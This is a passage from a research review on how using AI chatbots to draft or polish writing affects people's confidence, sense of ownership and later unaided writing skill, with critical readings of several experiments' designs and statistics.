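None of these studies randomly assigned people to different ways of using AI. Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues did so in an experiment published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, which Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes. They recruited about 270 people who worked in human resources, communications and management, and gave them writing tasks similar to those in their jobs. For the first task, some people wrote alone, some copied and pasted an AI response, and some wrote a draft and then refined it with the AI. Everyone then did a second writing task alone.

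After each task, participants rated their self-efficacy, their ownership of the text, how meaningful the work felt, how much they had enjoyed it and how satisfied they were with the result. The researchers defined self-efficacy as confidence in completing a task without AI, so "I can" in this experiment doesn't include what someone can do with AI's help.

Pasting lowered self-efficacy and meaningfulness by nearly 10% and ownership by nearly 20%, compared with writing alone. But at first, people who pasted enjoyed the task more and were more satisfied with the result than people who wrote alone, by up to 29%. When everyone wrote the second task alone, those who had pasted still had lower self-efficacy and found the work less meaningful. Their satisfaction was 21% lower than that of people who had written alone both times.

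People who drafted first and then refined their text with AI did not differ meaningfully from people who wrote alone in self-efficacy, meaningfulness or ownership. They also avoided the drop in satisfaction on the second task. This fits Bandura's theory, since drafting gave them some practice that people who pasted AI text didn't get.

The percentages are hard to compare with results from other studies because they depend on the scale used. For example, if people who wrote alone averaged 5.5 on a seven-point scale, a 10% drop would be about half a point, close to the average drop in the essay experiment.

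It is also unclear how long the loss lasts. The whole experiment took 20 to 30 minutes, so a loss that lasted into the second task lasted perhaps a quarter of an hour. Yin's explanation is that people who paste see that AI can do the job well and feel that they are not needed. Another possibility is that the second task felt harder to them because they had not practised. People who wrote alone had practised during the first task, and people who drafted first had practised a little, but those who pasted had not written anything. To separate these explanations, researchers could have a fourth group do something unrelated during the first task, such as watching a video, and then write alone.

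The researchers told people to paste, so low confidence could not have caused the pasting. But the instruction may have made the experience worse. Someone who chooses to paste in a routine reply at work has decided that the reply isn't worth her time. The participants had to hand in text they had not written, on a task that resembled their own job, and then say how capable they felt.

The finding that drafting first did no harm has a wider margin of error than it seems to. If the three groups were about equal, each had around 90 people. With groups of that size, the margin of error on a difference between two averages is about 0.3 standard deviations either way:

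1.96 × √(1/90 + 1/90) ≈ 0.29

So polishing could have lowered self-efficacy by a quarter of a standard deviation without the study detecting it, but the result makes a large loss from a single session unlikely.

### What 13 students can show

The small pilot in the last section, *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, suggests the opposite. Korean undergraduates each wrote two argumentative essays in one online session, with up to 30 minutes for each. Some used ChatGPT only for ideas, some only for wording, some for both, and some not at all. After each essay, students rated statements about it from 0 to 100. The researchers recruited 21 students but excluded eight, mostly for missing sessions or breaking rules, which left 13.

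| Help from ChatGPT | Students | Average rating over both essays | Average change from first to second essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 5 | 76.6 | −5.7 |
| Ideas only | 2 | 80.1 | +11.1 |
| Ideas and wording | 4 | 82.2 | +0.5 |
| None | 2 | 61.8 | +1.3 |

The wording-only group used ChatGPT in the way closest to polishing. Most members wrote a complete draft and asked ChatGPT to revise all of it. All five lost confidence between the first essay and the second. The researchers, like Park and colleagues, attribute the drop to comparison with the polished version.

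If each student had been equally likely to go up or down, all five would have gone down one time in 32. That sounds like decent evidence, but a reader would have been just as struck if all five had gone up, or if the students with full AI help had all moved together. The size of the fall is also very uncertain. The five changes had a standard deviation of 5.6, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

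−5.7 ± 2.78 × 5.6 / √5 ≈ −12.7 to +1.3

The average change in the group without AI was +1.3, right at the edge of that range.

The groups of two are even less informative. The average and standard deviation imply that one of the students who got help with ideas rose by about 23 points and the other did not change. In the group without AI, one student averaged about 79 and the other about 45. The researchers say the low scorer was used to writing with AI. Without her, the group without AI would have been slightly more confident than the five students who had help with wording.

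The AI groups also gave their first rating after the first essay, when they had already used ChatGPT. The 5.7-point fall is therefore the change between the first polished essay and the second, and cannot show whether the first one raised or lowered confidence. The researchers rightly call the work a pilot and ask for larger studies. Its results justify testing sentence-level help in a few hundred people, but they provide almost no evidence that such help does harm.

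### AI as editor and AI as author

A larger experiment compared polishing with ghostwriting and found that both raised confidence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *The Value, Benefits, and Concerns of Generative AI-Powered Assistance in Writing*, asked 379 Americans to write an essay or a short story of 200–250 words. In the editing version, people wrote the text themselves and could send any part of it to ChatGPT, which was instructed to polish the text and add nothing new. They then decided whether to use the result. In the drafting version, ChatGPT wrote the first draft and people asked it for changes.

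To measure how much people value writing help, the researchers randomly offered each person either editing or drafting help. Each person then chose between writing alone for $3 and writing with the help for a different sum, between $1.50 and $4.50. People were willing to give up about $0.85 for a first draft, but only about $0.10 for editing. Less confident writers valued the help more, while confident writers who had to write a story wanted extra pay to accept editing.

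At the start and end of the study, people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were at six kinds of writing, including essays, stories and emails. For the second rating, they imagined writing in the same way as they had in the study. People who wrote an essay with editing help gained more confidence in essays, stories and the other kinds of writing than people who wrote one alone. Those who wrote a story with editing help gained no more than people who wrote one alone. Drafting help also raised confidence, even among people who wrote stories, but it did not raise confidence in writing stories.

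The main difficulty is that people in the editing group first rated their confidence in their writing in general, but at the end rated their confidence in writing with ChatGPT as their editor. Their ratings could rise because they had learned that ChatGPT was a good editor, even if their view of their own writing had not changed. People who wrote alone rated their confidence in writing alone both times. The comparison therefore mixes a change in confidence with a change in the task, and Li and colleagues did not test anyone without the tool afterwards.

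The groups also differed because people chose their own version. Li and colleagues adjusted for initial confidence, pay, age, education and familiarity with ChatGPT, but they could not adjust for everything. Someone who takes a lower fee to get editing help probably expects it to work, and people who expect help to work tend to feel better after it. The researchers could have reduced this problem by using the random payments, because a higher payment made people more likely to choose the help for reasons unrelated to their writing.

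Editing help reduced grammar and spelling mistakes but did not save time. Drafting help saved time on essays.

### Ownership

Ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own, follows a clearer pattern than confidence. In the 2024 experiment, people felt less ownership of texts ChatGPT had drafted than of texts they had written alone, but having ChatGPT edit their own writing made no significant difference. For essays, people given a ChatGPT draft were also less willing to take responsibility if someone criticised the text for misinformation, bias or invading someone's privacy.

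In *From Planning to Revision*, Gero, Long and colleagues (2026) had 253 people write short essays, some without AI and the others with AI help at one stage (planning, drafting or revising). All three kinds of help lowered writers' sense of ownership, planning help only slightly and drafting help the most. Ownership fell more when more of the text and ideas came from the AI. Essays with more from the AI were also better, so the help that most improved the essays also tended to lower ownership the most.

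Gero and colleagues found that the AI contributed significantly more ideas when it wrote a draft from a person's own outline than when it helped with planning. An outline leaves many small decisions open. If the office manager typed "late twice, boxes wet, refund" and asked for an email, the model would have to decide how much of a refund to ask for, how annoyed to sound and whether to mention future orders. Polishing a full draft leaves fewer of these decisions to the AI, but the model can still make some, as when it changed "a refund" to "a refund for both deliveries" in the earlier example.

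Gero and colleagues found that revising with AI lowered writers' sense of ownership, while Li and colleagues found no significant loss from editing. In Li and colleagues' 2024 experiment, people had chosen the editing help and could send ChatGPT a single sentence, and ChatGPT was instructed not to add new content. A model asked to revise a whole essay can change more.

Interviews suggest that it also matters whether the person or the AI writes first. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health support groups. One participant, who described the effort as an even split, felt most like the author when writing a reply first and then using the tool to strengthen it. Two others felt they were just cleaning up the AI's text, and one of them said it would have been better if the AI had refined their writing instead. The researchers conclude that the order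 of contributions matters more than their proportion.

That conclusion is hard to check with a few interviews, because people who write before the AI does usually also keep more of their own words. An experiment would need to compare people who wrote half of the text before the AI did with people who wrote half of it afterwards. *From AI dependence to reflective collaboration*, a set of interviews with students, suggests a third possibility, that control over the writing may matter. Students who set the goals, judged the AI's suggestions, revised in their own voice and could explain the finished work felt that it was theirs. Writers can keep this control whether they write before or after the AI.

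Writers' sense of ownership can change when their confidence does not. Bui, Salavath and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Without Taking Over*, randomly gave 401 people one of two kinds of help with a gratitude letter or a private reflection on what they were grateful for. One kind suggested the next words whenever the writer paused for a second, and the writer could press a key to accept them. The other asked a question after 20 seconds without typing, such as how a friendship had influenced a hobby, and never added text.

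The two groups reported the same writing self-efficacy afterwards. The experiment measured it only at the end, by asking about completing the task and getting past difficulties, and had no group without AI, so both kinds of help might have raised or lowered confidence. But people who got ready-made words were not noticeably less confident than people who got questions.

Writers' sense of ownership depended on how the researchers asked about it. When people rated how much the text felt like their own, those who got questions and those who got suggestions gave similar answers. When they had to move a slider between "me" and "AI", people who got questions gave themselves more of the credit. Among people who got suggestions, those who accepted more of them gave themselves less credit and reported less ownership and control. A writer can apparently feel that a letter is hers while admitting that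 a program wrote part of it, and that is a reasonable way to feel about a polished text too.

A study that reports only the average effect of AI use at work can hide differences between kinds of use. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a study of 408 people, found that doing a task with AI lowered ownership and made the work feel less meaningful, though less so for people satisfied with their jobs. In the workplace experiment by Lee and her colleagues, pasting AI output also lowered ownership and meaning, while drafting first did not.

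### Why the studies of polishing disagree

Three of these studies included people who wrote a draft and then had AI improve it. One found no loss of confidence, one found a loss, and one found a gain.

| Study | Who decided how people used AI | What people rated | Compared with | Result for drafting first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | The researchers, at random | Doing the task without AI | People who wrote alone | No meaningful difference |
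| *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* | The researchers | The essay they had just written with AI | The same students one essay earlier | Fell by 5.7 points out of 100 |
| Li and colleagues | The participants | Future writing with the same AI help | People who chose to write alone | Larger gain after essays, none after stories |

The results of the 2024 experiment and the workplace experiment are compatible. A person can come to believe that she writes well with ChatGPT as her editor, as in the 2024 experiment, while her belief about writing alone stays the same, as in the workplace experiment. Yao and Fan built their scale on this distinction.

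The pilot is harder to reconcile with these findings, because its students also rated work they had done with AI, and their ratings fell. Chance is the simplest explanation for a result from five people. If the fall was real, the wording of the statements may have contributed. One was "I was able to identify and correct grammatical errors in my writing". A student whose errors ChatGPT had corrected might truthfully give herself a low score, even if she felt no worse about her grammar. Another was about using her own language and style, which is closer to ownership than to self-efficacy. Gero and colleagues found that revising with AI lowers ownership, so a scale that includes ownership would probably fall when people polish.

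The two studies also differed in the kind of help the AI gave. The pilot's researchers told ChatGPT to be neutral and leave out the encouragement that chatbots often give with corrections, so that praise would not affect the results. The students mostly handed over a whole draft and got a whole revision back, while people in the workplace experiment worked with the AI on their own ideas and may have had more say in what changed.

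Experience with the task may matter as well. Participants in the workplace experiment wrote the sort of text they write for a living. A human resources manager who has written hundreds of staff announcements knows how good she is at them, and one smooth paragraph from a chatbot won't change her mind much. The students wrote about questions such as whether true liberty is possible without law, which few of them had probably written about before. They had less to go on when judging their own ability, so a polished version could have influenced them more.

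The number of rounds could also explain part of the difference. People in the workplace experiment polished one text and the students polished two, while writers in the experiment by Park and colleagues lost only about a tenth of a point per exchange. If people's ratings typically differ by about a point, a loss that small after one polished text would be far too small to detect with groups of 90. The loss might add up over dozens of texts, or it might stop after the first few, once people are used to seeing a better version of their own paragraph. The course in Ambon lasted long enough to find out, but its students rated their emails in general, not the emails they could write without ChatGPT.

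## How a polished version can teach

Most of the studies of confidence did not test how well people wrote without the tool afterwards. Some experiments that did test this found that people wrote better on their own after working with a polished version, even though they had put less effort into practising.

### An example made from the writer's own text

Suppose the office manager was once taught in a course to use fewer words. The advice is sound, but it doesn't tell her which words to cut. She wrote "Due to the fact that the delivery was late two times in May", and the chatbot returned "Two deliveries arrived late in May". Her version takes 13 words and the chatbot's takes 6 to say the same thing, so she can compare them to see how the advice applies to her own sentence. A model letter from a website might be just as well written, but she would have to work out for herself which of its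 good qualities her letter lacked.

A rewrite teaches the right lesson only if the changes are improvements. The chatbot also changed the refund she was asking for, and someone who treats every change as a correction could learn something false from that.

How much she learns depends on how long she works at it and on how much each minute teaches her:

learning = time spent practising × learning per minute

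A polishing tool usually cuts the time a writer spends on a text, but it may increase how much she learns per minute by enough to make up for that. If she sends the polished version without reading it, she learns nothing from it, however good it is.

Lira, Rogers and colleagues made this argument in *Coach not crutch* (2025, revised February 2026) and tested it in three experiments with 7,238 people.

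### Practising with a tool or alone

Participants, recruited through Prolific, first had two minutes to edit a badly written cover letter, so that the researchers could measure their initial writing skill. They then read a short lesson on five principles of professional writing from earlier work by Todd Rogers, one of the researchers. The principles are to use as few words, ideas and requests as possible, to make the text easy to read, to organize it so that readers can find things, to use only as much formatting as needed, and to make it easy to respond. The lesson gave one general example of each.

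In the practice experiment, the researchers then randomly divided 2,238 people into three groups. One group rewrote another bad cover letter alone. The second used a tool that rewrote the letter according to the five principles, and could edit the result before handing it in. The third did not practise. Both groups that practised also got one suggestion for improving their letter from an AI model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

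Everyone then had seven minutes to rewrite a new cover letter without AI, with copy and paste disabled. A day later, 87% of them returned and rewrote another letter on their own. GPT-4o scored every letter from 0 to 10 on each of the five principles, and the researchers averaged the five scores.

| Group | Practice letter | Test without AI | Test a day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised with the tool | 6.05 | 5.01 | 5.34 |
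| Practised alone | 4.58 | 4.53 | 4.79 |
| Did not practise | – | 4.41 | 4.73 |

While using the tool, people scored 1.47 points higher than those who practised alone. On the test without it, they were still 0.48 points ahead, about a third of the earlier advantage.

Lira and colleagues report this gap as an effect size, or d, which divides it by the spread within the groups, as in the Ambon course:

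d = (5.01 − 4.53) / 1.26 ≈ 0.38

The reported d implies a standard deviation of 1.26. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.38 means that the average person who practised with the tool scored higher than about 65% of those who practised alone, and that a randomly chosen letter from the tool group would outscore one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

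*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials in education. The effect of 0.38 is nearly four times as large, but a test taken a few minutes after a lesson, covering only what the lesson taught, will normally show larger effects than a school exam. The effect lasted overnight, with a d of 0.41 on the second test.

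The group that practised alone was a weak comparison. Its members scored only slightly higher than people who had not practised at all (d = 0.09), a difference that could easily be chance. This is not very surprising, since they only rewrote one letter for about four minutes with almost no feedback. The experiment shows that a few minutes of practice with the tool taught more than a few minutes without it, but a term of weekly writing with a teacher's comments would be harder to beat.

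The tool users also practised for less time, 3.73 minutes on average against 4.17 for people who practised alone, and they typed less and reported less effort. They therefore had to learn only about 12% more per minute to learn as much overall. Almost all of them (95%) changed something in the tool's version before handing it in.

### Professional editors and web search

The editor experiment, with 2,997 people, came closer to how most people polish their writing. Participants rewrote a bad cover letter by themselves, and the next day they tried to improve their own version. One group used the AI tool. Another got a rewritten letter and comments from a professional editor. The editors had 25 years of experience on average and earned $100 for 20 letters. The third group could look through Google results for cover letter examples and tips. Everyone then rewrote a new letter without help.

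The AI group averaged 4.98 on that test, the editor group 4.75 and the Google group 4.44. The AI group's advantage was d = 0.20 over the editor group and d = 0.46 over the Google group.

The poor result for web search is consistent with the idea that a tailored example teaches more. People who searched the web practised for longer than the AI group and also saw examples, but those examples were other applicants' letters. However, the AI's examples followed the five principles and most letters on the web would not have, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of a tailored example from the benefit of one that matched the lesson.

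To find out why people had learned more from the AI tool than from the editors, Lira and colleagues ran the tool on the letters the editors had worked on. GPT-4o rated the tool's versions much higher than the editors' (d = 1.66), and people comparing the two chose the tool's about twice as often. The researchers conclude that the AI group learned more because it saw better examples.

### Looking without writing

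If the learning comes from examples, people should learn from reading one without writing anything. In the experiment on examples, with 2,003 people, Lira and colleagues replaced the group that skipped practice with a group that only read an AI rewrite of the practice letter. They could not edit the rewrite, and the researchers did not label it as AI-written.

People who read the tool's example did as well on the test as people who had practised with the tool. They did better than people who had practised alone (d = 0.37), despite spending almost three minutes less on the practice phase, and were still ahead of that group a day later (d = 0.32). The difference between reading the example and working with the tool was 0.03, with a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Editing the tool's version therefore seems to have taught people little more than reading it did.

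In Bandura's theory, watching someone else succeed raises self-efficacy less than succeeding oneself does. These results suggest that watching can teach a skill as well as practice does, or better, at least when the practice lasts four minutes and comes with little feedback.

The example in this experiment was a rewrite of a letter that the researchers had supplied. The experiment therefore shows that people learn from examples, but not that they learn more from a polished version of their own draft. Researchers could test this by showing half the participants a polished version of their own letter and the other half a polished version of a stranger's.

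### What people picked up

People may copy an example without learning the principle behind it. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that when people saw an AI suggestion while writing, their text became more like it in wording, structure and sentiment. The effect was strongest when the suggestion was a complete answer, as a polished paragraph is, rather than an outline. A writer who copies the surface features of an example can do well on a similar task later the same day without knowing why the example was better.

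The scores for the separate principles in the practice experiment give some idea of what people took from the tool. These are the test scores without AI:

| Principle | Practised alone | Practised with the tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer words, ideas and requests | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Easy reading | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Easy navigation | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
| Formatting | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
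| Easy responding | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |

Formatting and navigation account for 1.71 of the 2.38 points in the last column, or about 72% of the gain. In these categories, GPT-4o gave credit for features such as bold type, headings and key information that the reader can see at once. These are easy to notice in an example and copy in the next letter. Scores for shorter words and simpler sentences, which most people want from a polishing tool, improved much less. Someone who looks at one rewritten letter for a few minutes can learn to put the important parts in bold, but probably needs many more examples to change how she builds a sentence.

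### What people expected and what they noticed

Most people expect AI to harm learning. Gallup surveyed 2,637 Americans aged 18 to 28 for Lira and colleagues in October 2025 and found that 79% agreed that AI makes people lazier and 62% that it makes people learn less. When the researchers showed the design of the practice experiment to 150 people, almost 65% predicted that people would learn more by practising alone than with the tool. Another 150 people, asked about the editor experiment, would have paid 38 cents for an editor's feedback and 28 cents for the tool's, largely because they thought editors would help more.

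People who used the tool worked less, as predicted, but they did not learn less. Some of those who expected less learning had reasoned that practising alone forces people to recall what they know, while AI just gives them the answer. That is a good argument when the answer is a number, but a rewritten letter also shows most of how to improve the original.

People who practised with the tool did not notice that they had learned more than those who practised alone. After the practice experiment, they rated their writing skill at 6.56 on average, compared with 6.61 for those who had practised alone, and the two groups gave similar ratings for how much they had learned. People who had practised alone rated their skill slightly higher than those who had skipped the practice (d = 0.13), although their writing was not measurably better. Perhaps the effort of practising made them feel that they had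 improved.

Lira and colleagues looked for an illusion of mastery, in which people mistake the tool's ability for their own, and found no sign of it. Participants' ratings of their own skill also help test the opposite worry, that a polished version makes writers think less of themselves. The difference in self-rated skill between tool users and people who practised alone was −0.03 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.14 to 0.08. The workplace experiment also found no loss of confidence among people who drafted first, but its margin of error was almost three times as wide. The result from Lira and colleagues is therefore the best evidence so far that a single session with a polishing tool does little harm to writers' opinion of their own skill.

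This evidence is less reassuring for people who polish their own work. The researchers wrote the practice letter, so a better version of it didn't imply that the participant had written badly. In the editor experiment, the tool improved letters that people had already reworked, and they rated their skill about the same as people who got an editor's help (6.74 against 6.76). But both groups saw their own work improved, so the comparison can't show whether that lowered their ratings. People in the Google group rated themselves a little lower than either (6.59) and correctly thought they had learned less.

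### Limits of the cover-letter experiments

All participants read the lesson before they practised. Someone who has just been told to make key information easy to find can see how the tool's version does it. The office manager's chatbot gives her the new email but not the principle, which she might not work out for herself. None of the experiments had a group that saw a rewrite without reading the lesson first, so the results may overstate how much people learn from everyday polishing.

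The test asked people to improve a bad letter that they had not written. That is a fair test of the skill that a polishing tool takes over, but writing a letter from scratch also involves deciding which jobs to mention and what to say about them, and the five principles offer only limited help with that. All of the experiments used cover letters, which are short and follow a familiar pattern. Lira and colleagues doubt that examples would work as well in mathematics or programming, where a finished answer often doesn't show how somebody arrived at it.

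The scoring also favoured the tool, because GPT-4o graded the test on the same five principles the tool used to rewrite letters. An editor who improved a letter in another way, such as by cutting a dull anecdote and expanding a good one, would have taught the participant something that earned few points. Two people who rated 100 of the letters agreed with GPT-4o about as closely as they agreed with each other (correlations of 0.70 and 0.74), but they rated by the same principles. When Anthropic's Claude did the scoring instead, the tool's advantage over practising alone fell from 0.38 to 0.28, and its advantage over editors from 0.20 to 0.12.

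As a check that did not depend on the principles, the researchers also showed other people pairs of test letters from different groups and asked which one would make them more likely to offer the applicant an interview. In the practice experiment, letters by people who had used the tool won 54% of their comparisons, against 50% for people who had practised alone and 47% for people who had not practised. If readers had always chosen the letter with the higher score, the tool group would have won between 61% and 63%. Readers' choices vary for many reasons, which pulls the figures towards 50%, so the real gap in quality may be somewhat larger than four points. Still, employers would probably notice the improvement less than the scores suggest.

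By the same measure, the AI group no longer had an advantage over the editor group, as both won 51% of their comparisons. The AI group did better than the Google group (51% against 47%), and people who had only read an example did better than people who had practised alone (52% against 47%). The tool seems to have taught about as much as an editor's feedback, and it answers immediately.

The experiments also cover only one session with the tool and, at most, a test the next day. Lira and colleagues leave open whether the gains would continue or reverse with repeated use. A person who polishes every email for a year will see hundreds of examples, but may stop reading them within a few months.

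Existing skill may also matter. In the cover-letter experiments, beginners and better writers gained about equally, though few participants were experts. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) describes a three-month field experiment with 133 American patent lawyers. An AI writing assistant improved the lawyers' patent drafts, and junior lawyers' drafts improved most. The results suggest that prior knowledge may determine whether people build skill with such a tool or let it replace their own. Junior lawyers have more to learn from a good draft but are less able to tell when it is wrong.

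### Essays written a week later

Contractor and Reyes dealt with some of these problems by having students write essays from scratch and come back after a week rather than a day. They recruited 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States and randomly decided who could use AI. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Students who could use AI had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, open on their screens. About a week later, 204 of the students came back, took a test on their topic and wrote another essay about it in 20 minutes, without any help.

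Three or four people with postgraduate degrees graded each essay without knowing who had used AI, and a language model graded it too. In the first session, essays by students with AI were slightly better overall (0.17 standard deviations, p = 0.245). A week later, when nobody had AI, the students who had used it earlier wrote essays that were better in style and clarity (0.30 standard deviations) and more relevant to the question (0.26). Their overall quality was 0.20 standard deviations higher, but the margin of error included zero. An AI detector flagged no more of their text than of the other students', so the gain probably didn't come from using AI in the second session.

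It is less certain which qualities improved. The graders scored five, and a strict correction for testing all five would require a p-value below 0.01. Neither style (p = 0.016) nor relevance (p = 0.041) meets that threshold. The human graders' scores showed a clear gain only in style, and the language model's only in accuracy. In another version of *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the significant gains are in style and use of evidence. The estimates for the first session have also changed. In a March 2026 draft, Contractor and Reyes wrote that graders had rated the essays written with AI more highly. Every estimate for the unaided essays is positive, and style is the gain that appears in both versions.

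Even the gain in style might come from knowing the topic better rather than from better writing skill. Students with AI also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on the knowledge test, both immediately and a week later, and both of their essays were about CRISPR. Someone who understands CRISPR better will usually write more clearly about it. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to set the second essay on a new topic.

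Polishing was also a small part of how these students used ChatGPT. Of their 435 prompts, 44% were requests for an explanation, 10% for changes to existing text and 2% for proofreading. Students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching for information. Their later essays may therefore have improved because they had read more, and the experiment provides little evidence of what a polished version of their own essay would have taught them.

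### Students who had AI write for them

Students differed greatly, which the average doesn't show. Contractor and Reyes had a language model read the chat logs and sort the students who had used AI by how they used it. They called it "automation" when the AI did the work, for example by drafting the essay, and "augmentation" when it worked with the student by explaining things or commenting on her writing. Of those who used AI, 49% used it only for augmentation, 32% only for automation, and 8% for both. The rest went off topic.

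Students who had AI do the work wrote much better essays in the first session than students without AI, by 0.54 standard deviations. A detector attributed more than half of the text in the first group's essays to AI, which helps explain the gain. A week later, without AI, their advantage was 0.02, so they were no worse off than students who had never had AI, but hardly better. Students who worked with the AI had almost no advantage in the first session (0.05) and a possible one later (0.22).

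The comparison between the two kinds of user is much weaker evidence than the comparison between students with and without AI, because the researchers randomly assigned access but the students chose how to use it. A student who was tired or didn't care about carbon capture would be more likely to ask for a finished essay, and would probably have written a weaker essay the next week anyway. The group without AI surely included such students too, but nobody can identify them because they had no chatbot to ask. The researchers therefore had to compare the students who asked for finished essays with everyone in the group without AI.

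Automation users spent 8% less time on the task than augmentation users and 17% less time reading and searching. This may be because AI wrote for them, but they may also have been less interested from the start. Contractor and Reyes adjusted for things like grades and admission test scores, but they could adjust only for differences they could measure.

The groups are also small. Among the students who wrote the second essay, roughly 30 were automation users and 40 were augmentation users, with students who did both counted in each group. For automation users, the 95% confidence interval on the later essay runs from about −0.45 to 0.48 standard deviations, so their real result could have been better than the augmentation users' or a good deal worse. Randomly assigning students to use AI only for explanations, only to improve their own draft, or to write the first draft would settle the matter.

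Still, the pattern is plausible, and it fits how the formula for learning works when someone skips the example. Other experiments, mostly outside writing, have found no gain or a loss when AI did the work for learners. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026) recalls finding only a few good studies in January 2026, all showing that AI without guardrails harmed learning. By November, after reading more than 75, Deming saw some cause for optimism. The Middlebury students had an ordinary chatbot without guardrails, and on average they learned more with it than without it.

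### What students believed about AI's effect

After the second test, Contractor and Reyes asked the students how many of the ten questions they thought they had got right, and how many they would have got right in the other group. The difference shows how much each student thought AI helped.

Students who had not used AI thought it would have raised their scores by 25.2 percentage points, or about two and a half questions. Students who had used it estimated a gain of 3.8 points, and the actual effect was 5.1. Those without AI may have imagined having a chatbot during the test, which would have helped more than having used one a week earlier. Or they may have overestimated how much AI helps.

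The close match between 3.8 and 5.1 applies to the average student. In the group that had AI, 45% of students thought it had made no difference to their score, 38% thought it had helped and 17% thought it had hurt. The typical guess was about 15 points away from the actual average effect, compared with 27 points in the group without AI. Some of that spread may reflect real differences, because AI probably helped some students more than others.

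Immediately after the first session, students who had used AI scored higher on the test than the others but rated their own knowledge no higher. They also rated themselves only 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale of how skilled and effective they felt, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups guessed that they had answered about 37% of the second test correctly, but the real average was 51%. In other tasks involving AI, by contrast, people often overestimate themselves.

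## How leaning on the tool can weaken skill

In the cover-letter and essay experiments, people who had worked with AI once later wrote at least as well without it, on average, as people who had not. It is harder to say whether years of polishing with AI would weaken a writer's skill, partly because people use "deskilling" to mean several different things.

### Missed gains, withdrawal and atrophy

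The office manager may keep every skill she started with but fail to improve, because the chatbot does the rewording that would have given her practice.

A writer who is used to having a chatbot tidy her rough drafts may write badly on the day it stops working. She may forget to check her spelling, or find a difficult letter so tedious that she puts it off. A week later she may be back to normal, because she had lost only some patience and the habit of checking.

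Skill atrophy would be a lasting loss of unaided writing ability. Suppose a writer scored 75 on unaided writing for ten years, used an AI polishing tool on everything for two years, and then scored 68 even after a few weeks to readjust to writing without it. The tool is a likely cause if colleagues who kept writing without it stayed at 75.

*When AI performs, what remains?* (Riva, La Rocca and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, uses two terms from medical education for part of this distinction. Never-skilling means failing to acquire an ability during training, and deskilling means losing one already acquired. Reports often confuse the two. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a *Nature* news article, presents a trial with 52 software engineers as a test of whether people are losing skills. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards,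 and those without one averaged 67%. But the quiz covered a programming library that was new to them, so the engineers with AI had failed to learn something rather than lost a skill.

Each outcome needs a different study to detect it:

| Outcome | Who takes part | When they write without the tool | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed gain | People still learning | Before the study, and some days after last using the tool | People who practised alone over the same period |
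| Withdrawal effect | People who have been using the tool | As soon as the tool goes, and again some days later | People who never had the tool |
| Atrophy | People who already write well | Before the tool arrives, and after months of use and some time to readjust | Equally skilled people who kept writing alone |

Studies often leave out the comparison group or a delay before the final test. Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a paper on how to test what people learn from AI fact-checking tools, recommends the delay because researchers who test people straight after practice can mistake a short-lived effect for a lasting one.

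### A semester of editing with ChatGPT

*A Cynical Pilot Study on AI-Assisted University Student Writing Development* (Thomas and Huntley, 2026) found no advantage for ChatGPT in improving students' unaided writing. The study followed 93 first-year university students in Japan who were learning English. Between April and July, they wrote five 15-minute essays in class under supervision, then revised them with a checklist that included questions like "Did I make any spelling errors?" One group revised alone, while the other asked ChatGPT for feedback based on the checklist and revised in response.

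Thomas and Huntley scored only the first drafts, which students wrote before any editing. Each draft received a score between 0 and 4:

quality = length + word variety + relevance + accuracy

Word variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Relevance is the share of sentences that are on topic, and accuracy is 1 minus the number of errors per word. The length score is 1 minus a fraction that shrinks as the essay gets longer.

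Between the first essay and the fourth, the average score rose from 2.77 to 2.97 in the self-editing group and from 2.82 to 2.97 in the ChatGPT group. The difference between the gains was not significant. Scores fell in both groups on the fifth essay. Thomas and Huntley attributed the drop to a harder topic and left that essay out of the comparison. They did not score the final versions that students wrote with ChatGPT, but describe them as relatively error-free. They conclude that ChatGPT polishes the text without developing the skill.

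The study is too small to show that students learned equally well from the two kinds of editing. Self-editing students gained about 0.04 points more than the ChatGPT group, and the reported test implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to 0.15. Since the total gain was only about 0.2, the ChatGPT group could have learned much less than the self-editing group, or somewhat more.

The score may be a poor measure of writing. In both groups, relevance rose by at least as much as the total score did (0.25 against 0.20 in the self-editing group), so without relevance neither group's score would have improved. The first essay was a self-introduction, and Thomas and Huntley counted phrases such as "Hello" and "Thank you for reading" as irrelevant. Students probably write more of those when introducing themselves than when describing their summer plans, so part of the improvement may come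 from the change of topic. Word variety also tends to fall as an essay gets longer, because words such as "the" repeat, so students lose points on that measure for writing more.

The ChatGPT group did better on accuracy, the part of the score closest to what people want from a polishing tool. Students who edited alone made nearly four more errors per hundred words in the fourth essay than in the first, while the error rate in the ChatGPT group hardly changed. ChatGPT's corrections may have taught students in that group something, but they also had 45 minutes of silent reading in English just before they wrote, while the other group read afterwards. Thomas and Huntley planned to swap the timetable in the second semester to test whether this mattered.

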